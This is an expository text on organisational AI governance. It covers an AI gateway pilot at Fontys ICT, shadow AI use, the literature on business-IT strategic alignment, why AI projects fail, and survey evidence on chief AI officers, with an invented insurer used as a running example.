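A gateway is software between an organisation's users and outside AI models. Every request passes through it, so the organisation can decide who may use which model, at what cost and in which country. Huijts and Suilen (2025), in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, describe one they ran for six months with 300 users at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences.

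Before that, staff and students used whatever they liked. Lecturers bought premium subscriptions on personal cards and claimed the money back one by one. Students connected their coursework to whichever provider had the most generous free allowance. Microsoft Copilot was the only tool under an official licence, and people there thought it weaker than the products they already knew. Then in December 2024 SURF, which runs the network for Dutch research and education, advised against deploying Microsoft 365 Copilot because of privacy risks. (It lowered its risk rating to medium the following September.)

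Users at Fontys ICT signed in with their university account and used an interface much like ChatGPT's. They chose from the models their group was allowed to use, each listed with its hosting region and relative cost. Requests went to servers in the European Union by default. Anyone who chose a model that ran only in the United States had to tick a box for each risk before the first conversation, and some of those models also needed approval.

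Students and researchers who wanted to connect their own programs to a model got a separate key with its own permissions and a limit of $10, with one top-up of $10 if they could justify it. Only one project needed more. Spending on the chat service never reached its shared limit of $500 a month.

Fontys ICT had not clearly made anyone responsible for setting the rules that the gateway enforced. The technical team added and removed models, judged exceptions to the European rule, and approved or refused requests for keys. It worked quickly, adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 a day after its release and answering most requests for keys within two working days. But there were no written criteria for choosing a model, and the team's members weighed things differently. Nobody was responsible for checking whether suppliers had changed their privacy terms, and Huijts and Suilen admit that this worked only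 because none did during the pilot.

In Weill and Ross's scheme, this is an IT monarchy that came about by default. The team was fast partly because it had no committee to ask, which complicates the complaint that IT departments are slow. Huijts and Suilen now want written criteria, scheduled reviews and an AI officer with authority over the model list. These measures may be sensible, but each could slow down the next release.

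The pilot had no known privacy incidents, but this is limited evidence that people used AI safely. The gateway records who used which model and how much it cost, but not what they typed. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the university cannot search for leaks, such as a lecturer pasting in a student's medical certificate. Huijts and Suilen report strong adoption but do not count the people who kept using personal accounts on their phones, where the gateway has no effect. They also ran the service themselves, and its users were people who work with computers for a living.

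### Limits on data, a register and training

A gateway controls what goes to a model but not what an agent does with the answer. If the motor claims bot uses a model to check whether an email is a complaint and then deletes the email, the deletion happens in the claims system, so IT has to limit the bot's access there to prevent it. A bot that signs in as its builder can usually do everything its builder can, and the claims system treats it as another handler. IT can instead give the bot its own account, which can read and sort emails but not delete them. Fontys ICT went further with sensitive data and ran some models on its own machines in the Netherlands.

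Limits on data access do little to stop staff from copying documents into chatbots, because a handler must read medical reports to do the job and can copy whatever they can read. Access limits work better on bots, which need far fewer records than the people who build them.

A register of agents lists what each one does, who owns it, which model and data it uses, what it can change, and who takes over when the owner leaves. One New Zealand requires every agent to have a named business owner, which would supply the most important entry. Companies differ a lot in how ready they are to keep such a register. Weill and Woerner (2026) describe how organisations govern "digital colleagues", AI systems that work as members of human teams. Among the 132 organisations that MIT CISR surveyed on this in September 2025, governance ranged from informal oversight to enterprise-wide structures. Where oversight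 is informal, it may be nobody's job to keep a register.

A register contains only the systems that people enter in it. Klotz and colleagues list ways to find the rest, such as help desk requests, staff surveys, reviews of how systems connect, and scans for installed software. These scans won't find a chatbot used in a web browser. Entries also go out of date. The bots in the Fortune 200 study kept gaining new tasks after release, so an entry for a bot that copies policy numbers may be badly wrong six months later, when the bot is also deciding which emails are urgent.

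Training helps people who don't know the rules. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of employees who broke their company's IT standards did not know they were doing so. One organisation in MIT CISR's research told staff they could put public information in their questions to AI, but never personal, strategic or proprietary data, and gave them a team to ask when they were unsure. Zoetis holds office hours twice a week. But training does little to stop people who know the rules and find them inconvenient, and some of the research Klotz and colleagues reviewed suggests that greater awareness of the risks may not reduce shadow IT.

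### Whether to tolerate it

The case for letting business users work without IT depends mostly on their knowledge of their own work. Klotz and colleagues describe a company whose staff had built a web platform, without IT, that let sales representatives and engineers draw constructions, schedule orders and calculate prices. An IT department with a long list of requests might never have built anything so specific. Productivity gains appear in 33% of the works they reviewed and new ideas in 25%, although most of these works are qualitative and few measured financial gains. The bot study is better evidence because it found that projects led by business users did well on outcomes other than the users' own satisfaction.

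The first reason to stop business units from using AI without IT is to protect confidential data, since a company can't retrieve what a claims handler has pasted into a personal account and may never learn that it happened. Systems that IT doesn't support cause problems more slowly. Only one or two people understand the motor claims bot, they have probably written nothing down, and the team gradually forgets how to do the work by hand. When the builder moves to another job and a screen in the claims software changes, the bot stops or, worse, keeps running and copies the wrong field. Klotz and colleagues found this dependence on a few people in 15% of the works, and security and privacy risks in 33%.

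Business and IT managers see these risks differently. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them. The difference may reflect what each group has to answer for. The claims team benefits from faster work, while a leak harms the whole company, and the CIO is probably the first to be held responsible. A claims director who had to answer for both speed and leaks might worry more about personal chatbot accounts and argue harder for a good official chatbot.

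Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban is not reasonable in general, but may be for critical processes and heavily regulated businesses. Insurance is heavily regulated, but most of what its staff do with a chatbot is harmless. The insurer could allow any tool for public information, require the gateway for anything about a customer, and forbid home-made systems from paying or refusing claims. The motor claims bot could then run through the gateway as long as it only copied and sorted information.

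All of this depends on the builder telling IT about the bot. If IT usually responds by switching the system off, the next builder will keep quiet, and the company will have no known owner for that bot and no chance to limit what it can access. IT would do better to promise that a disclosed system will keep running while IT and the business unit decide who should look after it, unless it is already exposing customers' data.

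## How business and IT staff reach joint decisions

Neither IT nor the claims department knows enough to decide alone who should look after the motor claims bot. The claims staff know why the bot skips certain policies, and the IT staff know what it could damage. Most decisions about AI also need knowledge from both sides, and a rule about who decides does not give the decision-maker the knowledge they lack.

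Suppose the insurer's claims director consults the CIO, as the rules require, before letting the triage system pay claims under £1,000 without review. The CIO reports that 1% of payments were wrong in tests, and the director accepts that. But of the 60,000 payments expected each year, 50,000 are for motor and home claims, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10,000 are for travel claims, with an error rate of 3.5% because the receipts come in a dozen languages. The director knows that travel could have a separate limit but doesn't know that the error rates differ, and the data scientists who have these figures don't know that a separate limit is possible. Although the director and the CIO followed the rules, the insurer will make 350 wrong travel payments a year, compared with 250 for motor and home claims.

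Lowry, Lowry and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving strategic alignment between business and information technology with information technology governance*, think many companies adopt IT governance mainly for show. They surveyed organisations about their governance mechanisms (committees, formal processes and communication channels) and their commitment to the principles of COBIT, a widely used framework for governing IT. Mechanisms were linked to business-IT alignment only through that commitment. Support from executives and the board strengthened both commitment and alignment. Respondents who admire how their company is run may have given high marks to everything, which would produce some of this pattern. Still, the result fits the travel claims, where the consultation took place but nobody learned what they needed from it.

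### The strategic alignment model

The best-known theory of how business and IT should fit together came from the same MIT centre as Weill and Ross's matrix, more than ten years earlier. In *Strategic Alignment*, an IBM-funded working paper, Henderson and Venkatraman (1990) argued that companies should stop treating IT as a department that carries out plans made elsewhere. They published the theory in a journal in 1993.

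It has four components:

- Business strategy covers which products and markets the company chooses, what it does better than competitors, and which partners it works with.
- Organisational infrastructure and processes are the company's structure, its workflows and its people's skills.
- IT strategy covers which technologies matter to the company, which technical strengths it needs, and what it makes, buys or develops with partners.
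- IT infrastructure and processes are the architecture, the routines for building and running systems, and the IT staff's skills.

Many companies had never separated IT strategy from IT infrastructure. Henderson and Venkatraman illustrate the difference with Eastman Kodak, which hired IBM to run its data centres. That decision belongs to IT strategy because it concerned Kodak's position in the technology market. How Kodak divided systems development between head office and its business units was a question of internal organisation, so it belongs to IT infrastructure.

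Strategic fit is the match between a company's position in the outside world and its internal arrangements, in both business and IT. Functional integration is the match between business and IT, in both strategy and daily operations. An insurer that promises payment within a day but whose claims handlers retype every form lacks strategic fit. If its handlers have a good process but the payment software runs only once a week, it lacks functional integration.

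Henderson and Venkatraman thought it a mistake to match the components two at a time, because the best answer for one pair can conflict with the best answer for another. They described four sequences, called perspectives, that each link three components. Gerow (2011), in *IT-Business Strategic Alignment*, uses the names from the 1993 article:

| Perspective | Where it starts | What changes next | What changes last | What managers take as given |
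|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy execution | Business strategy | Organisation | IT infrastructure | IT strategy |
| Technology transformation | Business strategy | IT strategy | IT infrastructure | Organisation |
| Competitive potential | IT strategy | Business strategy | Organisation | IT infrastructure |
| Service level | IT strategy | IT infrastructure | Organisation | Business strategy |

The American insurer USAA followed the technology transformation route. Its managers decided that a superior document-handling system was the best way to carry out their business strategy, and they developed one with a supplier, using imaging technology that was advanced at the time. The system required fundamental changes to USAA's data and applications.

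### One AI project, two perspectives

The invented insurer could develop its claims triage system through strategy execution. Its executives decide to keep customers by paying small claims within a day. The claims director leads the project and redesigns the work so that handlers stop reading simple claims and spend their time on disputed ones. The CIO's staff then connect a language model to the claims records and the payment software, as the new process requires. Everyone treats IT strategy as settled, so nobody asks whether the insurer should depend on its current AI supplier.

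Under competitive potential, the project starts in IT. The CIO's staff find a model that can price a repair from a photograph in under a minute, and the CIO asks the other executives what the insurer could sell with it. They might launch a cheap policy for phones and bicycles that settles claims on the spot. The claims department then needs evening shifts and a way to deal with customers who dispute the price. A technical possibility has changed the business plan, and the claims director has to adapt. The untested assumption this time is that the existing systems can handle the new policy. If the policy database updates only overnight, it will have no record yet of a customer who buys cover in the morning and drops the phone at noon.

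Using both perspectives can still leave a gap, even though together they cover all four components. Henderson and Venkatraman met a company that used both, and its managers considered the planning process ineffective. The company had examined the link between business strategy and the organisation twice, but had never checked whether the IT department could turn the IT strategy into working systems. Trouble moving from one generation of systems to the next contributed heavily to the project's failure. The insurer with the overnight database would have the same gap.

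Henderson and Venkatraman wanted managers to go through all four components of their model and then question the one they had started from. They admitted that this takes a lot of time and money. They supported the approach with argument and company examples, and said nobody should treat the model as instructions until researchers had tested it.

### Shared knowledge, and whether alignment pays

The model describes what managers have to match but gives little detail on how two people with different training come to agree. Blaize Horner Reich and Izak Benbasat studied this in 2000 using interviews and planning documents from ten business units of Canadian life insurers. They focused on what they called the social dimension of alignment, meaning that business and IT executives understand and are committed to each other's objectives and plans. Four things helped the two groups understand each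 other's current objectives: knowledge of each other's field, a record of successful IT projects, frequent communication, and a link between business and IT planning. Only the shared knowledge was associated with a common view of what IT should do for the business in the long run. The sample was small and came from one industry, but the finding makes sense. A claims director can learn in a meeting what IT is doing this year, but needs some understanding of the technology to judge what IT might make possible in five years.

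Gerow's dissertation at Clemson University combined the research on whether alignment goes with better performance. A search up to March 2010 found 184 papers, of which 64 had usable figures, covering 82 separate datasets. Gerow adjusted the correlations upward to allow for imprecise measurement, and later published a journal version with colleagues in 2014. The dissertation's figures, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, are these:

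| What matches | Financial performance | Productivity | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and IT strategies | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Business and IT infrastructure and processes | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Strategy on one side, infrastructure on the other | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The 0.43 figure comes from 22 datasets covering 3,356 companies and is the best supported in the table. Several of the others rest on fewer than ten datasets, and the ranges around them overlap, so comparing the rows is a poor way to choose a type of alignment.

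The 0.43 correlation depends heavily on how researchers measured alignment. In 13 datasets, they asked executives directly how well business and IT matched, and the correlation with financial performance was 0.56. In the other nine, they asked about the business strategy and the IT strategy separately and then calculated the match, and the correlation was 0.27. Alignment thus explained about 32% of the differences in financial performance with the first method and about 7% with the second. The lower correlation is more believable, because an executive at a profitable company may well assume that its departments work well together. Results from the nine datasets behind it also varied no more than chance and imprecise measurement would explain, while results from the other 13 varied widely.

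A real but modest relationship between alignment and company performance therefore remains. Gerow also points out that a correlation cannot show which came first, since companies that are already doing well have more money to spend on alignment.

The correlation between executives' mutual understanding and matching strategies was 0.63 across 25 datasets. It was 0.49 where researchers questioned two people in each company, and 0.27 in the four datasets where researchers calculated the match. Mutual understanding probably helps, though by less than the overall correlation suggests.

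### Objections to alignment

Systems built closely around this year's plan can make next year's plan expensive to carry out. If an insurer designs its systems to pay small claims quickly, and then decides to compete on price by catching more fraud, those systems may not have kept the evidence that fraud investigators need.

In 1990, Henderson and Venkatraman compared alignment to shooting at a moving target, because business and IT strategies have to be kept matched as conditions change. In one of their four perspectives, competitive potential, new technology can also change the business strategy. Gerow's figures offer slight support for the idea that alignment is useful beyond stable businesses. Across ten datasets, companies in less predictable markets tended to have more closely matched business and IT strategies (a correlation of 0.33). But this does not show that the well-aligned companies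 changed course any faster.

Later work suggests a narrower version of the objection. According to Temple University's *Is IT-Business Strategic Alignment Really That Important*, Dorothy Chau, Jason Thatcher and colleagues found that better structures and processes for IT could improve or impair a company's performance, depending on how well its business and IT strategies matched. Thatcher's summary is that companies with effective IT governance cope with mild misalignment but may suffer more from severe misalignment. A likely reason is that a disciplined organisation carries out the wrong plan thoroughly. They also found that a stronger shared understanding of IT's role reduced the damage, perhaps because people who understand each other's work notice sooner that a plan no longer makes sense.

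Digital business prompted a more basic objection to aligning business and IT strategy. If a company sells its products through software, it is hard to say where one strategy stops and the other begins, so there may be nothing left to align. Venkatraman came to hold a version of this view, and in 2013 he, Anandhi Bharadwaj and others argued that companies should fuse the two into a single digital business strategy.

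The disagreement is partly about words. Lowry and colleagues note that researchers have used "fit", "harmony", "fusion" and "integration" for much the same idea. Even with a single strategy document, the staff who know claims and the staff who know databases have different jobs. Thorogood and Woerner write that AI is blurring the line between the IT function and business units, but all four of their operating models still give the two sides different duties. Fusion seems a fair description of what a digital company's plan should look like, though somebody still has to get the travel claims figures to the claims director.

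### Misunderstanding in AI projects

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of why AI projects fail, based on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. The trade article *AI Apocalypse* quotes its main finding, that projects most often failed because of "misunderstandings and miscommunications about the intent and purpose of the project". The other causes were poor data, engineers' enthusiasm for new technology, too little spending on infrastructure, and problems that were too difficult for AI at the time.

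In a RAND example that IP Carrier (2024) quotes, business leaders ask for a model that tells them what price to set for a product. The technical team builds one that finds the price at which the product sells best, but the leaders needed the price that earns the largest profit margin. Either side could have caught this with one question, but both thought the request was clear. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure*, leaders lack detailed technical skills and data scientists lack the full business context.

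RAND's study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It attributed the often-quoted failure rate of more than 80% to "some estimates" and did not measure it. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) repeats the study's finding that 84% of the interviewees from industry blamed leadership, but those interviewees all build AI systems. Business leaders, whom the study did not interview, might have blamed the builders. The interviewees also criticised their own profession for chasing new tools, so they did not blame only leadership.

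The study is also dated. When companies still trained a model for each problem, a misunderstanding could go unnoticed for months before anyone saw a result. Now a claims manager can give a general model fifty old claims and see where it goes wrong the same afternoon, which makes it much easier to notice that a system solves the wrong problem. But the manager can't learn from this test how the error rate varies over 60,000 claims, or what the model will do once it can make payments.

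Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) offers better evidence because its researchers watched both sides at work. Arvind Karunakaran, Luca Vendraminelli and Devesh Narayanan followed AI developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023, concentrating on two projects by the same team. The first, a tool to improve how the company distributed products to its shops, succeeded. The second, meant to raise "retail productivity" (the ratio of a shop's sales to its payroll), failed. Given that order, the team's inexperience does not explain the failure.

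The successful project relied on about ten allocation specialists who shared one boss, did much the same task and saw it as central to their jobs. The developers knew whom to ask, and the specialists had good reasons to spend time with them. The other project involved nearly 200 store managers, who reported to different finance and district managers. Each ran a shop with its own customers and staffing needs, and many thought the ratio of sales to payroll had little to do with running a shop well. The developers had no authority over any of them. The managers may also have suspected that a tool for raising this ratio would lead to cuts in their staff.

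The two projects differed in all these respects, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. It does suggest that some failures involve more than misunderstanding. The store managers were a large, scattered group with no agreed answer, and clearer communication alone would not have produced one.

McClure and Gerdau, in a more recent review of 20 sources, also blame organisation more than technology. In one survey they cite, of 2,525 decision-makers, companies with more AI experience reported more difficulty with technical fit and regulatory compliance than newcomers did, which suggests that coordination gets harder as a company does more with AI. Their other evidence needs care, because they cite a finding that 91% of data leaders at large companies named culture and change management as the main obstacle to becoming data-driven, then present it as if 91% of AI implementation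 problems had such causes. Both also work for consultancies.

A project can fail because of constraints outside the two departments that ran it. In one case, General Motors used generative-design software to design a seat bracket that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original. The company never put it into production because its supply chain was built for stamped steel and could not handle the new shape.

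*From Dialectics to Multilectics* (Hietala, Ciriello and colleagues, 2025) examines a public hospital, a government agency and a municipality in Finland. These organizations had to reconcile innovation with rules such as the EU's AI Act, while also dealing with unclear law, contradictory institutional demands and ethical dilemmas. The paper argues that these tensions form networks and develop together, whereas information systems researchers have usually described tensions as pairs of opposites that people can resolve by finding a synthesis.

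An insurer's old claims files could create a network of staff with competing needs. The privacy officer wants to delete the files, the data scientists want to train on them, and the complaints team needs them to explain past refusals. Removing the names might satisfy the first two but leave the complaints team unable to find a customer's file. If the claims and IT departments met alone, they would miss this problem, because neither would think to invite the complaints team.

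### Working arrangements

Companies use several arrangements to bring the two kinds of knowledge together, and each creates a conflict over whom somebody works for.

The utility Hunter Water is adopting joint management of its platforms, called "two-in-a-box." Its main platforms support billing, field service and equipment maintenance. IT will manage business processes and data with the operations and customer units, manage cost accounting with finance, and manage the technology on its own. The change is still under way, so Thorogood and Woerner give no results.

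At the insurer, the claims operations manager and an IT manager might review one list of faults and requests every week. The claims manager says what each item is worth, the IT manager says what it would cost and what it might break, and nothing goes live until both agree. They still report to different bosses. The claims director may want the travel claims working before the summer holidays while the CIO wants the same engineers to replace the payment software, so the two managers may agree but get no support from either boss. Hunter Water's split helps with some disputes because everyone knows that IT makes the final decisions about the technology itself. Disputes over data and processes still need a named person above both managers who can settle them.

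One job at Italgas, the Italian gas distributor, involves a similar conflict. According to McClure and Gerdau, the company's new AI director reports jointly to the CIO and to an executive in charge of people, innovation and transformation. A director who reports to two executives hears both sides of a disagreement early, but also has to explain to one of them why the other's project came first.

A company can place IT specialists in the business units instead of pairing managers. The insurer might seat a data scientist among the claims handlers, who would hear them discuss claims and learn things that no written specification contains. If the data scientist reports to the CIO, the manager who appraises them rarely sees their work and can move them to another project that is short of staff. If the data scientist reports to the claims director, the work will follow the department's priorities,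 but there may be no senior colleague to check it, and the data scientist may find it hard to tell the director that a popular system needs another month of testing. Some companies split the job, with the unit directing daily work and IT setting professional standards. The specialist then has to resolve any conflict between the two.

Placing a specialist in a unit does not give that person any power there. The developers at the fashion company went to other divisions but still depended on the goodwill of the people they met. Karunakaran recommends that managers set rules in advance, such as requiring experts to answer developers' emails within a fixed time.

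Business staff can also join the technical team, as a finance specialist did in One New Zealand's AI and data team. An experienced claims handler could join the insurer's data scientists for a year to mark old refusals as right or wrong, write difficult test cases and read the first results. The handler would normally take daily instructions from the head of data and keep a job to return to in claims. The claims director loses a good handler and gains nothing until the system works, so may be tempted to send whoever the department can most easily spare. The handler may also find it awkward to tell a head of data with a release date to meet that the system is not ready. After a year or two away from claims, the handler's knowledge will be out of date and the insurer will need to send somebody else.

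A relationship manager carries requests and explanations between a business unit and the IT function. The Stanford researchers suggest a similar role to help information move between developers and experts across the company. Relationship managers usually report to the CIO, so the claims department may suspect that their job is to soften refusals. If the claims department employs them instead, IT staff may treat them as lobbyists. Either way, they have no authority over the people whose work they try to coordinate. They can also make direct conversation between the two sides seem unnecessary. The shared knowledge that Reich and Benbasat found so useful then ends up with one person, who may leave.

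Guardian Life, an American insurer, reorganised its technology teams into units that combine staff from several functions. Each unit is accountable for one product from start to finish, but someone must then keep data and security standards consistent across the units.

The fashion company's two projects give a rough guide to choosing between these arrangements. Like the allocation specialists, the claims handlers who read small claims do similar work under one director, so one or two of them could speak for the rest in an AI team. If the insurer wanted an AI tool for 200 independent brokers, no single broker could speak for the others. A relationship manager could help find out how the brokers differ, but the insurer would probably do better to start with fewer of them. The Stanford researchers similarly suggested that the developers could have begun with the 10 or 20 shops that were doing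 worst.

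## Chief AI officers and the executives whose authority they share

A joint team can combine knowledge of claims and IT, but it can't settle a dispute between two executives who each believe a decision is theirs. *Who in the C-Suite Should Own AI?* (Toby Stuart, 2026) describes such a dispute at an insurer that is one of the 500 largest companies in the United States. In January 2026, its chief executive called the senior team together to decide who owned AI.

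As the newsletter Leading Disruption retells the story, the CIO said AI agents were tools and therefore belonged to IT. The chief operating officer thought a workforce of agents was operations by definition. The chief financial officer pointed out that AI was already making underwriting decisions that directly affected profit. The chief risk officer saw systems that decide alone as a major risk, the head of human resources argued that agents were in effect workers, and the chief data officer said everything ran on the data office's permissions. The meeting ended without an answer. According to Andrews, who writes for an executive search firm, the company advertised for a chief AI officer a few months later.

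### What each executive can claim

The CIO runs the systems that any AI tool has to connect to. *AI and the CIO* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, argues that the CIO must remain "the guardian of the AI architecture" while the business functions answer for outcomes. If the CIO owns everything to do with AI, IMD expects accountability to become vague and projects to stall.

Some companies also have a chief technology officer (CTO), who usually leads the development of new technology while the CIO runs the internal systems. CTOs claim authority over AI on the grounds that only the people who build a system know what it can do. Their argument is strongest at companies that sell software, where AI is built directly into the product. The chief data officer decides who may use which records, and so can stop most AI projects before they start, but has no obvious authority over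 what a claims-processing system should do with the AI's output.

A chief information security officer protects systems and data from attack and misuse. An agent that can read every claims file gives an intruder one more way in, so the security chief has good reason to limit its access. Large companies are extending this job to cover AI. IANS, which sells security research, and the search firm Artico first asked security chiefs about AI in 2026, according to *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026). Among companies with revenue of at least $10 billion, 65% had a head of AI security, but only 18% had made it a separate job.

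The chief risk officer has a claim to authority over AI decisions because they oversee how much risk the company as a whole accepts. That claim matters most when one department would benefit from a system but the rest of the company would bear the consequences if it failed.

Stuart treats the quarrel as competition over jurisdiction, a concept from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who studied how professions such as medicine and law compete for control of particular kinds of work. Each executive at the insurer was right about part of AI, so arguing over who should own all of it could not have settled the dispute. Stuart advises companies to assign each specific AI decision to a named executive instead of looking for one owner. A chief AI officer might then coordinate these assignments. Stuart expects the competition to continue because the technology changes quickly, so someone would have to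 keep revising them.

The nine decisions about the invented insurer's claims system form a small map of this kind, which can work without anyone owning AI. But it covers only one system. If marketing's agent promises a customer something that the claims agent refuses, or a supplier that every department depends on doubles its prices, no single map covers the dispute. Stuart's story shows that executives' claims to authority over AI overlap, but not that companies with a map do better than companies with an AI owner.

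Smith (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Who should own AI?*, written for Catalyst, a non-profit organisation that studies workplaces. Smith concludes that naming an owner for AI matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance reviews and managers' authority. The evidence is a survey of 2,891 European leaders, who already shared accountability for complex outcomes that affect people. Because Smith infers the conclusion about AI from how leaders handle other shared responsibilities, the survey supports Stuart less strongly than its size suggests.

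### Schmitt's three problems and three responses

Companies made existing executives responsible for earlier technologies, such as the internet. Schmitt argues that this is harder with AI because three of its properties, including scattered accountability and behaviour that changes after release, together cause three problems among senior executives.

The first is overlapping authority, or "jurisdictional ambiguity". Deploying a model raises questions of feasibility, data, strategy and law, and a different executive has authority over each. Companies could usually settle such overlaps by dividing systems or processes among executives, but a model's judgement is harder to divide. Decisions then stall, or whichever executive acts first makes them.

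Another problem is that a department keeps the benefits of its AI while the whole company pays for failures. Suppose an insurer's marketing chatbot has a 1% chance each year of leaking customer data. A leak would cost the insurer £20 million, including £1 million from the marketing budget. A safeguard that halves the risk costs £50,000 a year. It saves the insurer £100,000 a year on average but marketing only £5,000, so a marketing director who looks only at the department's budget will not buy it. Schmitt calls these costs "accountability externalities" and expects companies to spend too little on controls because of them.

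The remaining problem is that somebody has to keep ranking projects, checking and replacing models, and settling conflicts between departments. Executives who already have full-time jobs can do this only by neglecting other work.

Companies can assign executive responsibility for AI in three ways. They can widen one executive's job, which produces titles such as chief data and AI officer. They can divide the work among several executives, who coordinate through committees. Or they can create a chief AI officer. The first two options, which Schmitt calls extension, avoid adding another senior executive, use authority that people already accept, and prevent some disputes over who is responsible for what. Schmitt considers extension the more efficient choice while AI is important to a company but doesn't yet define it.

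Adding AI to an existing executive's role can fail in three ways as AI spreads. Executives may respond slowly to AI risks because their old duties compete for time, and committees can slow them further. They may lack the right skills, since running a data centre is poor preparation for judging whether a model treats applicants fairly. And customers, regulators and staff may not know who is responsible for AI. At the invented insurer, a chief data officer who was also responsible for AI might spend the spring working to meet a regulator's deadline for data records while errors in travel claims kept rising.

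Schmitt turns the theory into four propositions:

| Proposition | Prediction | What the data can show so far |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Companies are more likely to create the post when their AI has all three properties, each of which strengthens the effect of the others | No direct test, only which kinds of company made appointments |
| Form | The executives a company already has, and who controls the systems AI runs on, determine which response it chooses | A rough test, which went against the simplest version |
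| Effectiveness | A chief AI officer helps only with a place in the top team, a budget and formal decision rights | How senior the officers are, but not whether they succeed |
| Evolution | Extended jobs become separate posts as AI grows more central, and existing executives absorb separate posts once the work is routine | Very few changes, over about two years |

The third proposition comes with a warning that an officer without authority can point out a problem but can't solve it, and may become one more person claiming a say in a decision that already involved too many. If the CIO and the claims director disagree about releasing a system, a chief AI officer who can only give an opinion prolongs the discussion but can't settle it.

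### What the data say about the theory

Schmitt states that the data inform the propositions but do not directly test how they work. The first proposition comes closest to being tested, using a panel of 6,801 US companies from 2016 to 2025, in which 70 companies appointed their first chief-level AI executive. Larger companies and technology companies were more likely to do so. Companies in regulated industries were not more likely to do so, after controlling for size and for whether they were in technology. This counts slightly against the theory, which expects its strongest effects in regulated settings, but 70 appointments are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

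Companies that already had a chief data officer or chief digital officer had about 2.5 times the odds of appointing a chief AI officer. Schmitt suggests that these earlier jobs provide a foundation for AI leadership. Another possibility is that some companies create executive titles more readily than others.

For the second proposition, Schmitt compared 97 US companies that had made an appointment. Of the companies that already had a data or digital chief, 56% created a separate AI post, compared with 43% of those without one, although the existing chief might have been expected to take on AI. Only about 18 of the 97 companies had such an executive, so the difference could be due to chance. Schmitt suggests that some data chiefs may defend their existing responsibilities while the company creates another post beside them. That is plausible, but a theory that allows for either a separate post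 or an expanded role should include a way to predict which will occur.

Schmitt reports that only 10% of appointments to dedicated posts came with board-level seniority. A database of the top executives named in US companies' annual pay disclosures has included only nine people with AI in their titles. Most chief AI officers therefore seem to lack at least one of the three conditions for effectiveness, although we can't tell from titles who holds a budget.

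Schmitt also counted keywords in 141 appointment announcements. Of these, 83% mentioned creating value, 72% coordination across the organisation, 70% strategy and 55% changing how people work. Only 23% mentioned governance or risk, which Schmitt considers the main reason for having the post. The 83% figure is nearly meaningless, because "growth", "product" and "customer" all counted as value creation and most press releases use such words. The 23% figure is more informative and, if anything, too high, because Schmitt searched whole announcements, including the biographies.

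### 258 organisations or three in four

Schmitt built a census of AI executives from BoardEx, a database of board members and senior managers worldwide. In August 2026, 258 organisations had a chief-level AI executive, up from 29 in 2022. Of these, 127 had a dedicated chief AI officer, 134 had an executive with a combined title, and three had both. Adding senior heads of AI brings the total to 310.

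Surveys suggest that chief AI officers are far more common than Schmitt found. IBM (2026) announced in May that 76% of organisations in its survey of 2,000 chief executives had one. That is about 1,520 organisations, nearly six times as many as Schmitt found worldwide. Fortune (2025) cites an Amazon Web Services survey of 3,739 senior IT decision-makers in which 60% of organisations already had a chief AI officer and another 26% planned to appoint one in 2026.

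Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Schmitt counts only people whose title contains "chief", "officer" and a reference to AI, or who are a senior "head of AI", and leaves out vice-presidents and directors of AI. A chief executive answering a survey may report having a chief AI officer because a chief data officer or a vice-president leads the company's AI work. In a separate 2026 survey of AI leaders, IBM itself used "CAIO" for heads of AI and for chief data and AI officers.

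The samples differ too. The median organisation in the chief executives' survey had annual revenue or a budget of $5.8 billion, according to IBM's full report, *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026). Schmitt's US panel includes much smaller companies, and its larger companies are more likely to make an appointment. BoardEx must also miss some people, particularly at private companies and public bodies. The 258 is best read as a minimum for formal titles, and the 76% as the share of large organisations whose chief executive can name somebody in charge of AI.

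IBM's press release says that the share of companies with a chief AI officer rose from 26% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. The 26% comes from an earlier study in which IBM was looking for chief AI officers to interview, while the 76% comes from asking chief executives about their own companies. Schmitt's count also rose steeply, so the post has spread, but these two surveys don't show that the share nearly tripled in a year.

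### Who answers for AI, according to whom

The IANS and Artico survey asked who held primary accountability for AI governance. Only security chiefs answered:

| Company revenue | Security chiefs who answered | Named the security chief | Named the CIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

At the largest companies, 22% of security chiefs named a chief AI officer or head of AI as accountable for AI governance. That was the most common answer, but it came from only about 16 people, against 13 who named the CIO. If three-quarters of big companies have a chief AI officer, as surveys of job titles suggest, most of those officers are not the person their security chief would hold accountable.

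The security chief's share falls as companies grow, perhaps because a small company has fewer executives to choose from. That share may also be overstated, since the respondents were describing their own importance. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. Stuart might not object, because respondents at a company that assigns each AI decision separately would say the same. Hinton treats the lack of a single accountable executive as a gap that will matter when a company claims on its insurance after an AI failure.

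Board members and senior executives also disagree about what matters most in being ready for AI. The pay and leadership consultancy Pearl Meyer surveyed 108 of them in February and March 2026. Among board members, 45% put clear executive ownership and decision rights in their top three factors, compared with 22% of senior executives. Executives were more likely to choose data quality, infrastructure and security, at 49% compared with 18% of board members (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*).

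Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer thinks executives worry less about ownership than directors do because executives can see that many people have a hand in AI, while directors see from outside that nobody is in charge. The difference may also come from their jobs, since directors need to know whom to question at the next board meeting, while executives need usable data quickly.

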